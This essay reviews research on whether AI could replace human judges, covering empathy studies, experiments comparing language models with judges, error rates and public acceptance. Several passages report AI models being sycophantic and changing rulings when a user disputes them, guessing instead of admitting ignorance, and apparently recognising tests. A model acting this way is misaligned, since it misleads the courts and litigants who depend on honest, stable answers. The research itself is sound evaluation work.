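The experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues and by Rubin and colleagues are compatible. AI tends to write more comforting replies than people do, and readers rate the same reply lower when they think a machine wrote it. Which effect is larger depends on the setting and on whose replies the AI's are compared with. In Festor and colleagues' two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants rating advice about relationships, labelling the advice as AI or human hardly changed the ratings. The AI's advice scored higher for recognising feelings and for wanting to help, but not consistently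 higher for sharing feelings. However, the researchers had instructed the model to sound human and then picked the texts that earlier readers found most human. That may have made the label less believable or less important.

People may also want a human even when they like the AI's words better. In the first three studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose a human reply between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher when they did choose them. The preference is modest, and these studies don't show whether litigants would have a stronger one in court.

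These findings are hard to apply to judges because participants were rating kind words to one person, with no opposing party, and the AI did not have to decide anything or disappoint anyone. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' final experiment included a score for "validation", which covered agreeing with the person and confirming their feelings, and AI outscored the crisis-line volunteers on that too. But a judge cannot agree with both of Ella's parents, and should not confirm either parent's account before testing it, so a model that scored top marks for validation might make a poor judge.

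*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a review in which pooled results from 13 studies favoured AI over health professionals on perceived empathy, but most of those studies used only text and many relied on raters who were not the patients. The paper concludes that the results do not establish moral competence. The AI's wording may also be formulaic, judging by the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). A template may comfort someone who reads it once, but it would look worse if a court used it for every parent who lost their case.

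The ratings weaken one version of Sumption's claim, that machines cannot even appear to understand people. They do not show whether a machine can tell if a sad story is true, or judge how much weight to give it if it is.

### When feeling distorts justice

Judges in England and Wales swear to treat all manner of people "without fear or favour, affection or ill will". Sharp noted in her lecture that medieval judges had to swear to do right to rich and poor alike, and that an Act of 1868 settled the modern wording. On its face, the oath conflicts with an argument that judges need an emotional response, because affection is an emotional response and judges swear to act without it.

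Experiments suggest that judges do not always set aside their feelings about a litigant. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave American judges hypothetical cases in which the legal question stayed the same but the litigant became more or less likeable. In one, a man had pasted a false US visa into his genuine Peruvian passport, and the judges had to decide whether this was forgery under a statute. Some judges read that he had come to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment, and others that he had come to kill someone for a drug gang. His motive was irrelevant to whether this was forgery, but judges were more likely to find forgery when he had come to kill. The researchers concluded on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, that judging is apparently not "law all the way down".

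Evidence from real courts carries more weight than evidence from hypothetical cases, in which nobody goes to prison. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. Judges gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win. Unexpected wins had no effect. The extra punishment fell mainly on black defendants, and the result came from judges who had studied at the university. Chance can produce odd patterns in court data, but it is a less likely explanation here because a defeat should upset those judges most.

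Findings like these support the case for machine judges that Zoe McCallum made on Inforrm's Blog in November 2026. In *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, summarises her point that the time of day does not affect AI's judgements. He agrees that people are far more biased than AI, but thinks they can sense many small differences between cases that they could never put into words. He may be right, but if a judge can't explain what she senses, neither she nor an appeal court can tell whether it is insight or the effect of last Saturday's football result.

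The law professor Terry Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, objected to the choice between heart and head. She accepts that the forgery case and others like it show likes and dislikes swaying decisions that should have depended only on the law. But these cases do not test everything emotion does in judging. A judge's anger at a carer who starved an old man, for example, may draw her attention to how serious the offence was, and she can then check whether the evidence justifies the anger. The football study has the same limit, because a bad mood after a defeat is hardly empathy.

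Sumption's supporters can also point out that compassion is already part of the law. Aristotle argued that general rules go wrong in particular cases and need correcting by equity, a fairness that looks at the case itself. English chancellors built a separate court on a similar idea and used it to soften the harsh results of the ordinary law. In the seventeenth century, the lawyer John Selden complained that the court's standard changed with each chancellor and might as well be the length of his foot. Later chancellors answered this complaint by turning equity into settled doctrine.

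Sharp's lecture gives a modern example, an appeal she heard in 2023 by a woman who had pleaded guilty to using poison to end her own pregnancy. Doctors and academics had written to the sentencing judge asking him not to send her to prison. The appeal judges called the letter inappropriate and said that a letter from campaigners for tougher abortion laws would have been just as wrong. But they shortened and suspended the sentence, for legal reasons they gave publicly. When Sharp announced the result, she said the case called for compassion rather than punishment.

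The judicial oath excludes feelings for or against a party, but leaves room for compassion that the judge can justify with reasons that would apply equally to anyone else in the same position. This is a good answer to the claim that law should be cold, but a weaker argument against AI judges, because once a judge has turned compassion into reasons, another reader can understand and apply them without having shared the feeling.

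### Sumption's earlier views

Sumption has sometimes sounded more like an advocate of rules than of moral response. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man could recover money he had paid for an illegal bet on shares. All nine justices agreed that he could. The majority wanted judges to weigh several factors in such cases, including whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. Sumption objected that this would replace a rule of law with judicial discretion and make the outcome uncertain. He preferred a rule, and applying rules is the part of judging that software handles most easily.

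In his 2019 Reith Lectures, later published in *Trials of the State*, Sumption applied the argument to politics. He complained that judges had stretched human rights, especially the right to private and family life, to decide moral questions on which voters disagree. He thought Parliament should decide these questions, because people can compromise there and later change their minds. When an audience member asked him about helping a relative to die, he answered that it should remain a crime and that people should sometimes break the law. On that view, compassion may be admirable in a relative but should not guide the court.

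The lectures and the 2026 article can be reconciled. Sumption was asking in the lectures which questions judges should decide at all, and describing in the article how they should decide the ones they have. Parliament told judges to put a child's welfare first, so a judge who responds morally to Ella's situation is doing what Parliament asked. Sumption's 2019 objection would apply if the judge used that response to invent a new right.

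*Patel v Mirza* fits less well, because Lord Sumption resisted moral weighing there in an ordinary private dispute. Together, his views suggest that moral response has an important but limited place in judging. This is a narrower claim than his statement, quoted by Irish Legal News, that a judge's work "can never be impersonal". A judge who enforces a clear time limit is being impersonal, and Lord Sumption would probably have approved of that when he was younger.

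### Susskind on results, Quinlan on experience

Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and law for 45 years, thinks the argument about judgement rests on a confusion. He is writing mainly about lawyers, but his point applies equally to judges. According to Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, he describes judgement as a human process for managing uncertainty, so asking whether AI can exercise it is like asking whether submarines can swim. He thinks the important question is whether machines can handle uncertainty. He says they clearly can, using vast amounts of data where a lawyer has only personal experience, and concludes that "the judgement objection falls away." *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), an article by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, also judges AI by what it produces. It takes up the Turing test, which asks whether a machine's conversation could pass for a human being's.

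Susskind's argument works well for much of Ella's case. In predicting whether the summer visits would happen, a system with records of thousands of earlier moves might well do better than a judge who has handled thirty and never heard how they turned out. But while people can check whether a submarine has reached port, they can't check whether Ella's weekends with her father mattered more than her mother's happiness, because she will live only one of the two lives and the question is partly about values. More data would not remove that uncertainty. Susskind could fairly reply that human judges can't check their answers either, but his comparison with submarines does not help to settle who should make a choice that nobody can verify.

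He expects AI to administer even family law "differently, but sensitively", helped by systems that detect and express human-like emotions. But he concedes that society may regard human involvement in criminal law as "intrinsically important". If so, better results alone would not justify using a machine judge in criminal cases. It is not obvious why this reasoning should apply only to crime, since having a child moved to the other side of the world is worse for a parent than many criminal sentences.

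Quinlan starts by accepting nearly all of Susskind's argument. In an August 2026 lecture, he said he had been kept awake by the fear that AI might one day produce outcomes as learned as those of human judges, but fairer and more predictable. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Quinlan had asked AI to rewrite a poem he loves as a song that Taylor Swift or Nick Cave might have written. He thought qualia were missing, which is what philosophers call the way experiences feel from the inside, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of grief. People who have such experiences, and know that others have them too, made the law and keep it going. Quinlan fears that if machines take over its judgments, the law will lose touch with those experiences and become unrecognisable.

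This argument is better than the usual one about empathy because it doesn't depend on machines giving worse rulings. It also suits the common law, in which judges develop the rules as they decide cases. If machines decided the appeals, later machines would learn from their rulings, and after fifty years the law of negligence might contain little that any person had thought reasonable. But people would still elect Parliament, which could change the rules, and would still bring their own experiences to court as evidence. Quinlan's fear is therefore most serious for the higher courts, whose decisions bind others, and much less serious for parking appeals, which set no precedent.

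## How do AI models decide cases compared with human judges?

Researchers have given the same cases to language models and human judges, and the models have applied the law more strictly. The cases are few, and the judges decided all of them on paper, without watching any witnesses. The experiments therefore test Sumption's claims about logic and moral response much better than his claim about impression.

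### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison reuses an experiment on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), the law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. A lower court had convicted the defendant of helping others commit war crimes. The legal question was whether people who help an army are guilty of aiding its atrocities even if they did not aim the help specifically at those crimes.

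Spamann and Klöhn gave each of 31 judges one of four versions of the same case, so about eight judges read each version. The versions differed in whether a precedent, an earlier decision on the same point, supported the lower court's ruling or went against it, and in whether the defendant was fairly sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

The defendant's character affected the rulings, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. The precedent was weak, and the experiment included so few judges that it could easily have missed a modest effect. It is therefore better evidence that sympathy influenced the judges than that the law did not.

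Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by rewording their instructions, but failed. They called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge", meaning one that applies the legal rules and ignores everything else.

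Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said models learn law from the "official story", his term for the formal reasoning in published judgments, which leaves out what actually moved the judge. In the war-crimes appeal, for example, anyone who read only the judges' written reasons would conclude that they had been arguing about precedent. Students learn from the same kind of text, which may be why they resembled the model.

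### A road accident and some newer models

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 US federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a driver who gave a friend a lift and injured the friend in a crash. The judges had to decide which American state's law applied. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court to use the law of the place where the crash happened, while a standard might require it to use the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion.

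GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. This comparison depends on treating one answer as correct, which is easy to defend when a rule makes the place of the accident decisive. It is harder to defend under a standard, because a judge who weighs the connections differently hasn't obviously made a mistake. Still, Posner said in his lecture that some of the judges had made plain factual or legal errors, and the model made none.

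The war-crimes appeal showed a sympathy effect, but judges in the road-accident case did not noticeably favour the more sympathetic party, in an experiment with twice as many judges. The *Heart Versus Head* experiments, with the false visa, did find a sympathy effect. Judges probably respond to sympathy in some kinds of case and not in others, and a civil claim over a car crash may move them less than a war-crimes appeal.

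The largest comparison, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on short descriptions of cases in which a rule and fairness supported opposite outcomes. The people balanced the two. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. They became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would decide, but they stayed far more rigid than the people.

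### Fairer, or missing something?

The war-crimes appeal supports Sumption's description of judges, because the defendant's character influenced them and did not influence GPT-4o. It is less clear whether the case supports his conclusion that AI should never replace them. A defender of GPT-4o could say that the judges treated a man more harshly for being unpleasant, and that no legal system permits this. Someone defending the judges could reply that the law on aiding war crimes was unsettled, and that experienced people reasonably let a defendant's character decide a close question.

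The experiment cannot settle whether sympathy belongs in a ruling, because it measured what changed the rulings, not which rulings were right. Repeating it with many more judges would give a more precise estimate of sympathy's effect but would not resolve that dispute. Posner and Saran accepted this in their introduction, writing that the answer may depend on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries". According to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the columnist Jason Willick wrote in *The Washington Post* that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that perhaps these are the same thing.

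Posner and Saran have not always been so neutral. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they concluded that AI should support human judges in ways that respect "the unique value of human judgment". That may be right, but it is a value judgment they brought to the data. In his 2026 lecture, Posner relied on the model's resemblance to the students, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but mainly because students have never run a hearing and don't know much law yet. That doesn't show that sticking to precedent is one of their faults.

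Katz and Zamir's results are a stronger criticism of the models, because they apply whether or not sympathy should influence a judge. English law often requires a judge to follow a rule and consider fairness in the same decision. A judge sentencing the burglar, for example, must follow the guideline, which allows for mercy because of his dying parent. A model that can do only one at a time would get the law wrong. All three models tested are now old, though. GPT-5's success in the road-accident case does not show whether newer models balance rules and fairness any better, because that case had no conflict between them.

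### Getting the law right

The judges and models in these experiments were given the relevant law. Real judges have to find it, or rely on lawyers to find it, and pick out what matters from a long file. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), produced mostly by researchers at Seoul National University, tests this kind of work with 1,414 true-or-false questions drawn from Korean cases. Each question presents a statement about a real judgment that is either correct or deliberately flawed. A typical flawed summary contains nothing false but leaves out a fact on which the decision depended. Three Korean lawyers checked the answers.

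The 13 models tested did worst at picking out relevant precedents and noticing omissions. Omissions matter most for the way judges in England already use AI, since a summary could leave out a fact like the burglar's dying parent. On this evidence, asking a second model to check the summary would not be a safe remedy.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Human judges marked the models' work. The models averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. The judges found "cardinal errors" behind fluent prose, and one comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models were from 2025, so the marks are out of date, but the warning about fluency probably still applies because better models also write better.

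More recent exam results are harder to interpret because other models often do the marking. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses Brazilian exams for would-be judges. Its four marking models ranked the models tested almost identically, with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. This agreement shows that the markers share a standard, but it might be the wrong one. In the Polish study, a model's marks differed substantially from the human judges'. The gap seems to have narrowed since. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared possible markers with human experts and found that GPT-5.4 passed 66.3 per cent of the items and the majority of experts passed 67.7 per cent, though they disagreed about some individual answers.

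### Guessing and invented law

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is how often, when a model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

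These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Suppose a court asks a hundred questions about past cases and a model answers eighty correctly. At a rate of 59 per cent, it would give about twelve false answers to the other twenty, and at 4 per cent about one. For citing law, a court's choice of model may therefore matter more than whether the technology in general is improving. A model that answers slightly fewer questions correctly could be safer if it more often declines to answer the rest.

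A court would also give its model a database of real judgments to search, which reduces the need to guess, but *TriBench-Ko* cites research from 2025 in which legal research tools with this kind of search still hallucinated. A database also makes some errors harder to notice. Anyone can discover an invented case by looking it up, but when a model cites a real case for something the court never held, someone has to read the judgment to catch the error.

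A model may also rely too readily on a false source. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its life. They gave models the relevant documents, then altered details such as the date on which a law took effect. Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard anything that looked misleading, they tended to rely on the altered documents, even when these contradicted what they had learned in training. They did so more than in matching tests on medicine, and larger models were more susceptible. The test used mostly small, freely available models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, so the size of the problem today is uncertain, but a dishonest litigant could exploit it.

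*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that by July 2026 one database had recorded 1,598 cases of invented sources in documents that lawyers and litigants had submitted to courts. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look for these. If a judge's own AI invented a source, the parties might first see it in the judgment, when their only remedy would be an appeal.

### The same case, argued in a different order

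A fair decision-maker should give the same answer to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from real disputes and found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes named different winners when asked the same question twice. This happened even with the models' randomness set to the minimum.

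In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 set-ups of newer models on 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the real judges had disagreed with one another, so either answer was defensible. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. In each trial, the model acting as judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by two different models, and named a winner.

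Because the researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, a judge unaffected by the quality of the arguments would have found for each advocate about half the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63 and just over 90 per cent of trials, depending on the model acting as judge. Judges should be open to persuasion to some degree. Parties have a right to a hearing because a good argument might change the judge's mind, and Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge whom nobody can persuade is a bad one. But a judge who is too easy to persuade could put a litigant in person at a disadvantage against a skilled barrister.

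The order of the parties and their arguments can change an AI model's decision. Suttle and Lillis reran some of the trials with that order reversed, which has no legal significance, and the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of them. The highest figure came from a small model set to minimum reasoning. For the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 11 to 18 per cent. Part of that is ordinary randomness, since the same models departed from their usual answer 3 to 11 per cent of the time even when they saw no arguments.

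In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the facts and an argument against its original ruling, and it changed sides in 11 per cent of trials. When they also showed it that ruling, as though a user were disputing it, it changed sides in 55 per cent. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. A judge who tested an AI's draft by arguing with it might therefore learn very little if the AI changed sides.

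These results seem to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary far less than people do, but the difference is mostly due to the cases used. A model applies a clear rule every time, as in the road accident, but small changes in presentation can change its decision in cases where good judges disagree. Consistency is also a disadvantage when the answer is wrong, because courts that all used the same model would all misread a statute in the same way. If one judge in Leeds misreads it, judges elsewhere will probably read it correctly and an appeal court will notice the conflict.

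### Bias between litigants

The evidence on bias is mixed. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models on 177,100 sets of case facts, changing details such as the characteristics of the people involved. *TriBench-Ko* summarises the result as "pervasive inconsistency and bias". By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no demographic bias in any of its 36 planned comparisons, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients, changing only the person's name. They also planted artificial biases of known size to confirm that their method could detect them.

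Vohra and Ravikiran did not test legal decisions, so their result cannot refute the earlier one. They also found that the models nearly always recognised an obvious test. A model might treat people more evenly in a test it recognises than in a real file, where a name appears once in two hundred pages. The clearest bias they found was towards whichever candidate came first on the list, and it was as large as any demographic effect they measured. A court could deal with that quite easily by running each case in both orders, which it can't do with a human judge.

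### How consistent are human judges?

Human judges also disagree about identical cases. In a 1974 experiment for the Federal Judicial Center, the American courts' research body, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges the same 20 files and asked them to propose a sentence for each. For one extortionist, the answers ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Legislators later introduced sentencing guidelines, partly because of findings like this. Guidelines in England and Wales now limit the range too, so the spread today should be smaller.

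Asylum decisions show that the problem continued after the 1970s. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American immigration judges who worked in the same building. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The judges heard different cases, but chance differences between those cases are very unlikely to explain so large a gap. By comparison, a model whose decision changes in 11 to 18 per cent of the hardest appeals does not seem especially erratic. The comparison is rough, because nobody has tested human judges by reversing the order of the arguments in those 15 cases.

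The most famous evidence against human judges is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end, but the rate recovered after a meal break. The study suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

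Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last in each session, and such prisoners usually fare worse at any time of day. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that much of the effect could come from how judges plan their sessions. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end the session with short refusals, whether hungry or not. Food may make some difference, but a fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing is far too large for hunger to explain.

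### The case for a robot, and the case from due process

Zoe McCallum, a media barrister at Matrix Chambers, used the parole study in her opening speech for the motion "This house would rather be judged by a robot", though she acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers dispute it. She argues that an AI judge could read every reported case, decide consistently, work quickly and explain itself more honestly than a human one. The published speech lists Claude as a joke co-author and includes a warning that the views may be neither author's own, so it is best read as advocacy.

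Her point about honesty is the strongest. She says judges mostly construct their reasons after they have decided, and those reasons do not always match their thinking. The war-crimes appeal supports this, since the defendant's character influenced the judges and they did not mention it. She hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, will one day let people check a model's reasons against its actual processing. For now, litigants cannot verify a model's reasons any more than a judge's. Posner says it is unclear whether the reasons today's models give are "the motivations for their actual decisions".

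McCallum's argument is weaker when she says that the progress of AI reasoning has doubled every four months since 2019. Her own footnote gives a doubling time of about seven months for that period, and four months only for 2024–2026. Those figures refer to the length of the tasks that a model can finish with 50 per cent reliability, which is too low a standard for a judge. On bias, she points out that only 1.6 per cent of judges in England and Wales are black, and that 70 per cent of court judges used to be barristers. This lack of diversity does not prove that their rulings are biased. Developers can choose more varied training data, as she says, but that would not guarantee fair rulings.

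She also jokes that a machine publishes its error rate while a human judge publishes a "finding of fact". She is partly right. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) similarly argues that people can measure a model's uncertainty and so decide when to distrust it. A court could run a case through a model a hundred times, changing the wording and the order, and see how often the result changed. But this would show only how stable the answer is. GPT-4o reliably ignored sympathy, for example, but we can't infer from its reliability whether it should have.

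Todd Smith, who works for the District of Columbia government, John Howard, who is at the District's Court of Appeals, and Ralph Edezhath connect the technical and theoretical limits of AI to due process, a litigant's right to a fair procedure under the US Constitution. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), they intend their analysis to cover current and future tools, and any automated system that relies on a language model predicting one token after another. They offer a way to identify which parts of a court's work a high-performing model could do without violating due process, rather than proposing to keep AI out of the courts.

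This approach exposes a gap in McCallum's argument, which is mostly about averages. Suppose a model decides 95% of cases correctly and human judges decide 90% correctly. A woman who lost because her argument was presented second still did not get a fair hearing, despite the model's better average. But a prisoner who lost because his judge was tired has the same complaint. Courts have treated human judges' failings as compatible with due process for centuries, partly because litigants can challenge a judge's reasoning on appeal. If litigants could challenge a model's decision just as effectively, its technical limits would be a weaker reason to exclude it.

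Posner would rather have a human decide the closest cases. He told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His reason, that people can argue with another person's decision, has more to do with what litigants will accept than with who gets the law right. His experiments don't show that a human would decide these cases correctly more often.

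## Do people accept a ruling less readily from a machine?

Sumption predicted that people would accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human being. Researchers can test that prediction, but it combines three questions that may have different answers. Before the case, the homeowner with the leaking roof might tell a pollster that he wants a human judge. After a machine has ordered him to pay the builder £20,000, he might or might not think the procedure was fair. He then has to decide whether to pay, appeal or ignore the order, whatever he thinks of the procedure. People often pay parking fines they consider outrageous, so fairness ratings are an imperfect guide to compliance, and what people tell a pollster before a case is probably a worse one.

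### Why people put up with losing

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began the work with mock disputes, thought people wanted a say mainly because it might change the result. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation on students who had to work towards a target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, so students evidently valued having a say even when it couldn't change the target.

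For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. People who felt that the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see those authorities as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and they probably understated how often they broke the law. Still, he and Lind helped to establish that people accept losing more readily when they have a chance to put their case, an impartial judge, respectful treatment and proper reasons.

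A machine could supply much of this. Software can take down the homeowner's account, ask follow-up questions and go back to an answer that made no sense. It has no ties to the local building trade. It can also write reasons that deal with every point he raised, which a judge with six more cases that day may not have time to do. But in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) review this research and point out that a chance to speak helps only if people feel that someone has listened. Explanations also have to seem sincere, and the people who ask for them are usually those who lost.

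Respect is harder for a machine to convey. Lind and Tyler argued that people value courtesy from an authority because they take it as a sign that they belong to the community. AI can produce kind words, as the ratings of its empathy show, but it can produce them for everyone without effort, so the homeowner has little reason to take them as a sign that he belongs. He might even conclude that the state gave him a machine because it did not think his case worth a person's time.

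### Three cases against John Smith

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas in September 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, John wants a refund on a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter after waving a gun at a bank clerk, who died of a heart attack. John loses in every story, and in the third he gets the maximum sentence.

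The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. Participants rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points. These gaps are roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size.

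In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points, and a decision that people could understand raised them by 0.30. Neither effect differed detectably between the algorithm and the human judge. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants apparently saw some value even in that. An algorithm that offered a hearing and a clear decision scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither.

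Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset people's distrust of machine judges by giving those judges better procedures. This is a weaker argument for machine judges in England and Wales, where people with a contested case can normally expect a hearing and reasons from a human judge. When both kinds of judge offered the same procedure, people still rated the human judge higher.

The researchers also asked people how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether John had been able to make his case, and whether the decision-maker understood his point of view. They attributed 29 per cent of the gap to beliefs about accuracy, 27 per cent to beliefs about thoroughness, 12 per cent to beliefs about whether John's perspective was understood, and only 2 per cent to beliefs about his chance to speak. The small shares for the last two give limited support to Sumption's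 emphasis on empathy. But the percentages depend on assumptions that the researchers could not check, including that no hidden attitude affected both how accurate and how fair people thought the algorithm was.

Better machines might close the gap if doubts about accuracy cause much of it, but people would probably need to see a machine perform well over time, or hear that it does from someone they trust. Participants in the bail story were told that the algorithm was highly accurate, in almost the same words that others read about the human judge, and they still trusted it less.

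### When the person rating the decision has lost

The people who rated the judges in John's lost cases had lost nothing themselves. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, put participants in the loser's position and found the opposite preference. They ran six experiments with 2,794 people, mostly using imaginary workplace disputes decided by either a human resources manager or an AI system. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined competing with another intern for credit on a project and a job offer. Those who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale. In the second, 421 American adults imagined a dispute over a bonus, and the losers rated the AI 0.53 points fairer. Winners' ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

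Losing mattered much more than who made the decision. Losing lowered the human manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points in the first experiment and 2.35 in the second. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, similarly found that people's opinion of how universities allocate topics to students depended on whether the decision favoured them, not on whether AI had made it.

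Choi and Chao also tested how people respond to a small but real setback. They had 218 students practise clicking on dots, then told them all to do five extra rounds, supposedly because either an AI or a research assistant had found their practice unsatisfactory. The students thought the AI was fairer, largely because it seemed unemotional. Those who thought the decision-maker was fairer did better in the final round, which the researchers took as a sign of continued effort. Someone who has just lost a case may likewise find it reassuring that the decision wasn't personal, although Sumption considers AI's lack of feeling a defect.

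That reassurance may be fragile. In the last experiment, with 1,092 people, the AI lost its advantage over the manager after participants read that AI can copy the biases of the people it learns from. Any British court that introduced AI judges would do so amid plenty of news coverage about biased algorithms.

These results also may not apply directly to courts. An employee may suspect a human resources manager of having favourites or protecting the company, while a judge is independent and gives reasons in public. People who prefer an AI to their manager might still prefer a judge to an AI. Choi and Chao found that losers accepted a decision more readily when they thought it fair, but the use of AI could also make losers less willing to accept a decision for other reasons. The experiments therefore do not establish that losers accepted the AI's decisions more readily overall.

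In a game designed by Locci and Massoni (2025), players who kept back money from a common fund paid a real-money penalty, and could choose whether a computer or another participant would impose it. Serious rule-breakers preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. Afterwards, players rated harsh penalties about equally fair whether the computer or a participant imposed them. But when the participant could choose between a harsher and a milder scale, and chose the milder one, players thought the penalty fairer than the same one from the computer.

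Players seem to have given the human credit for lenient penalties, but not to have blamed the computer more than the human for harsh ones. Harsh penalties are the closest match to the adverse decisions Sumption discusses, so this result counts against his prediction. However, only a few euros were at stake, and the players had chosen who would punish them.

People's choice of decision-maker is a poor guide to how they will feel about the decision. In *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to decide how to redistribute money. Yet according to the 2022 version of the paper, participants thought better of the decisions humans made. If courts offered a machine judge, many litigants might likewise choose it and still be dissatisfied with its rulings.

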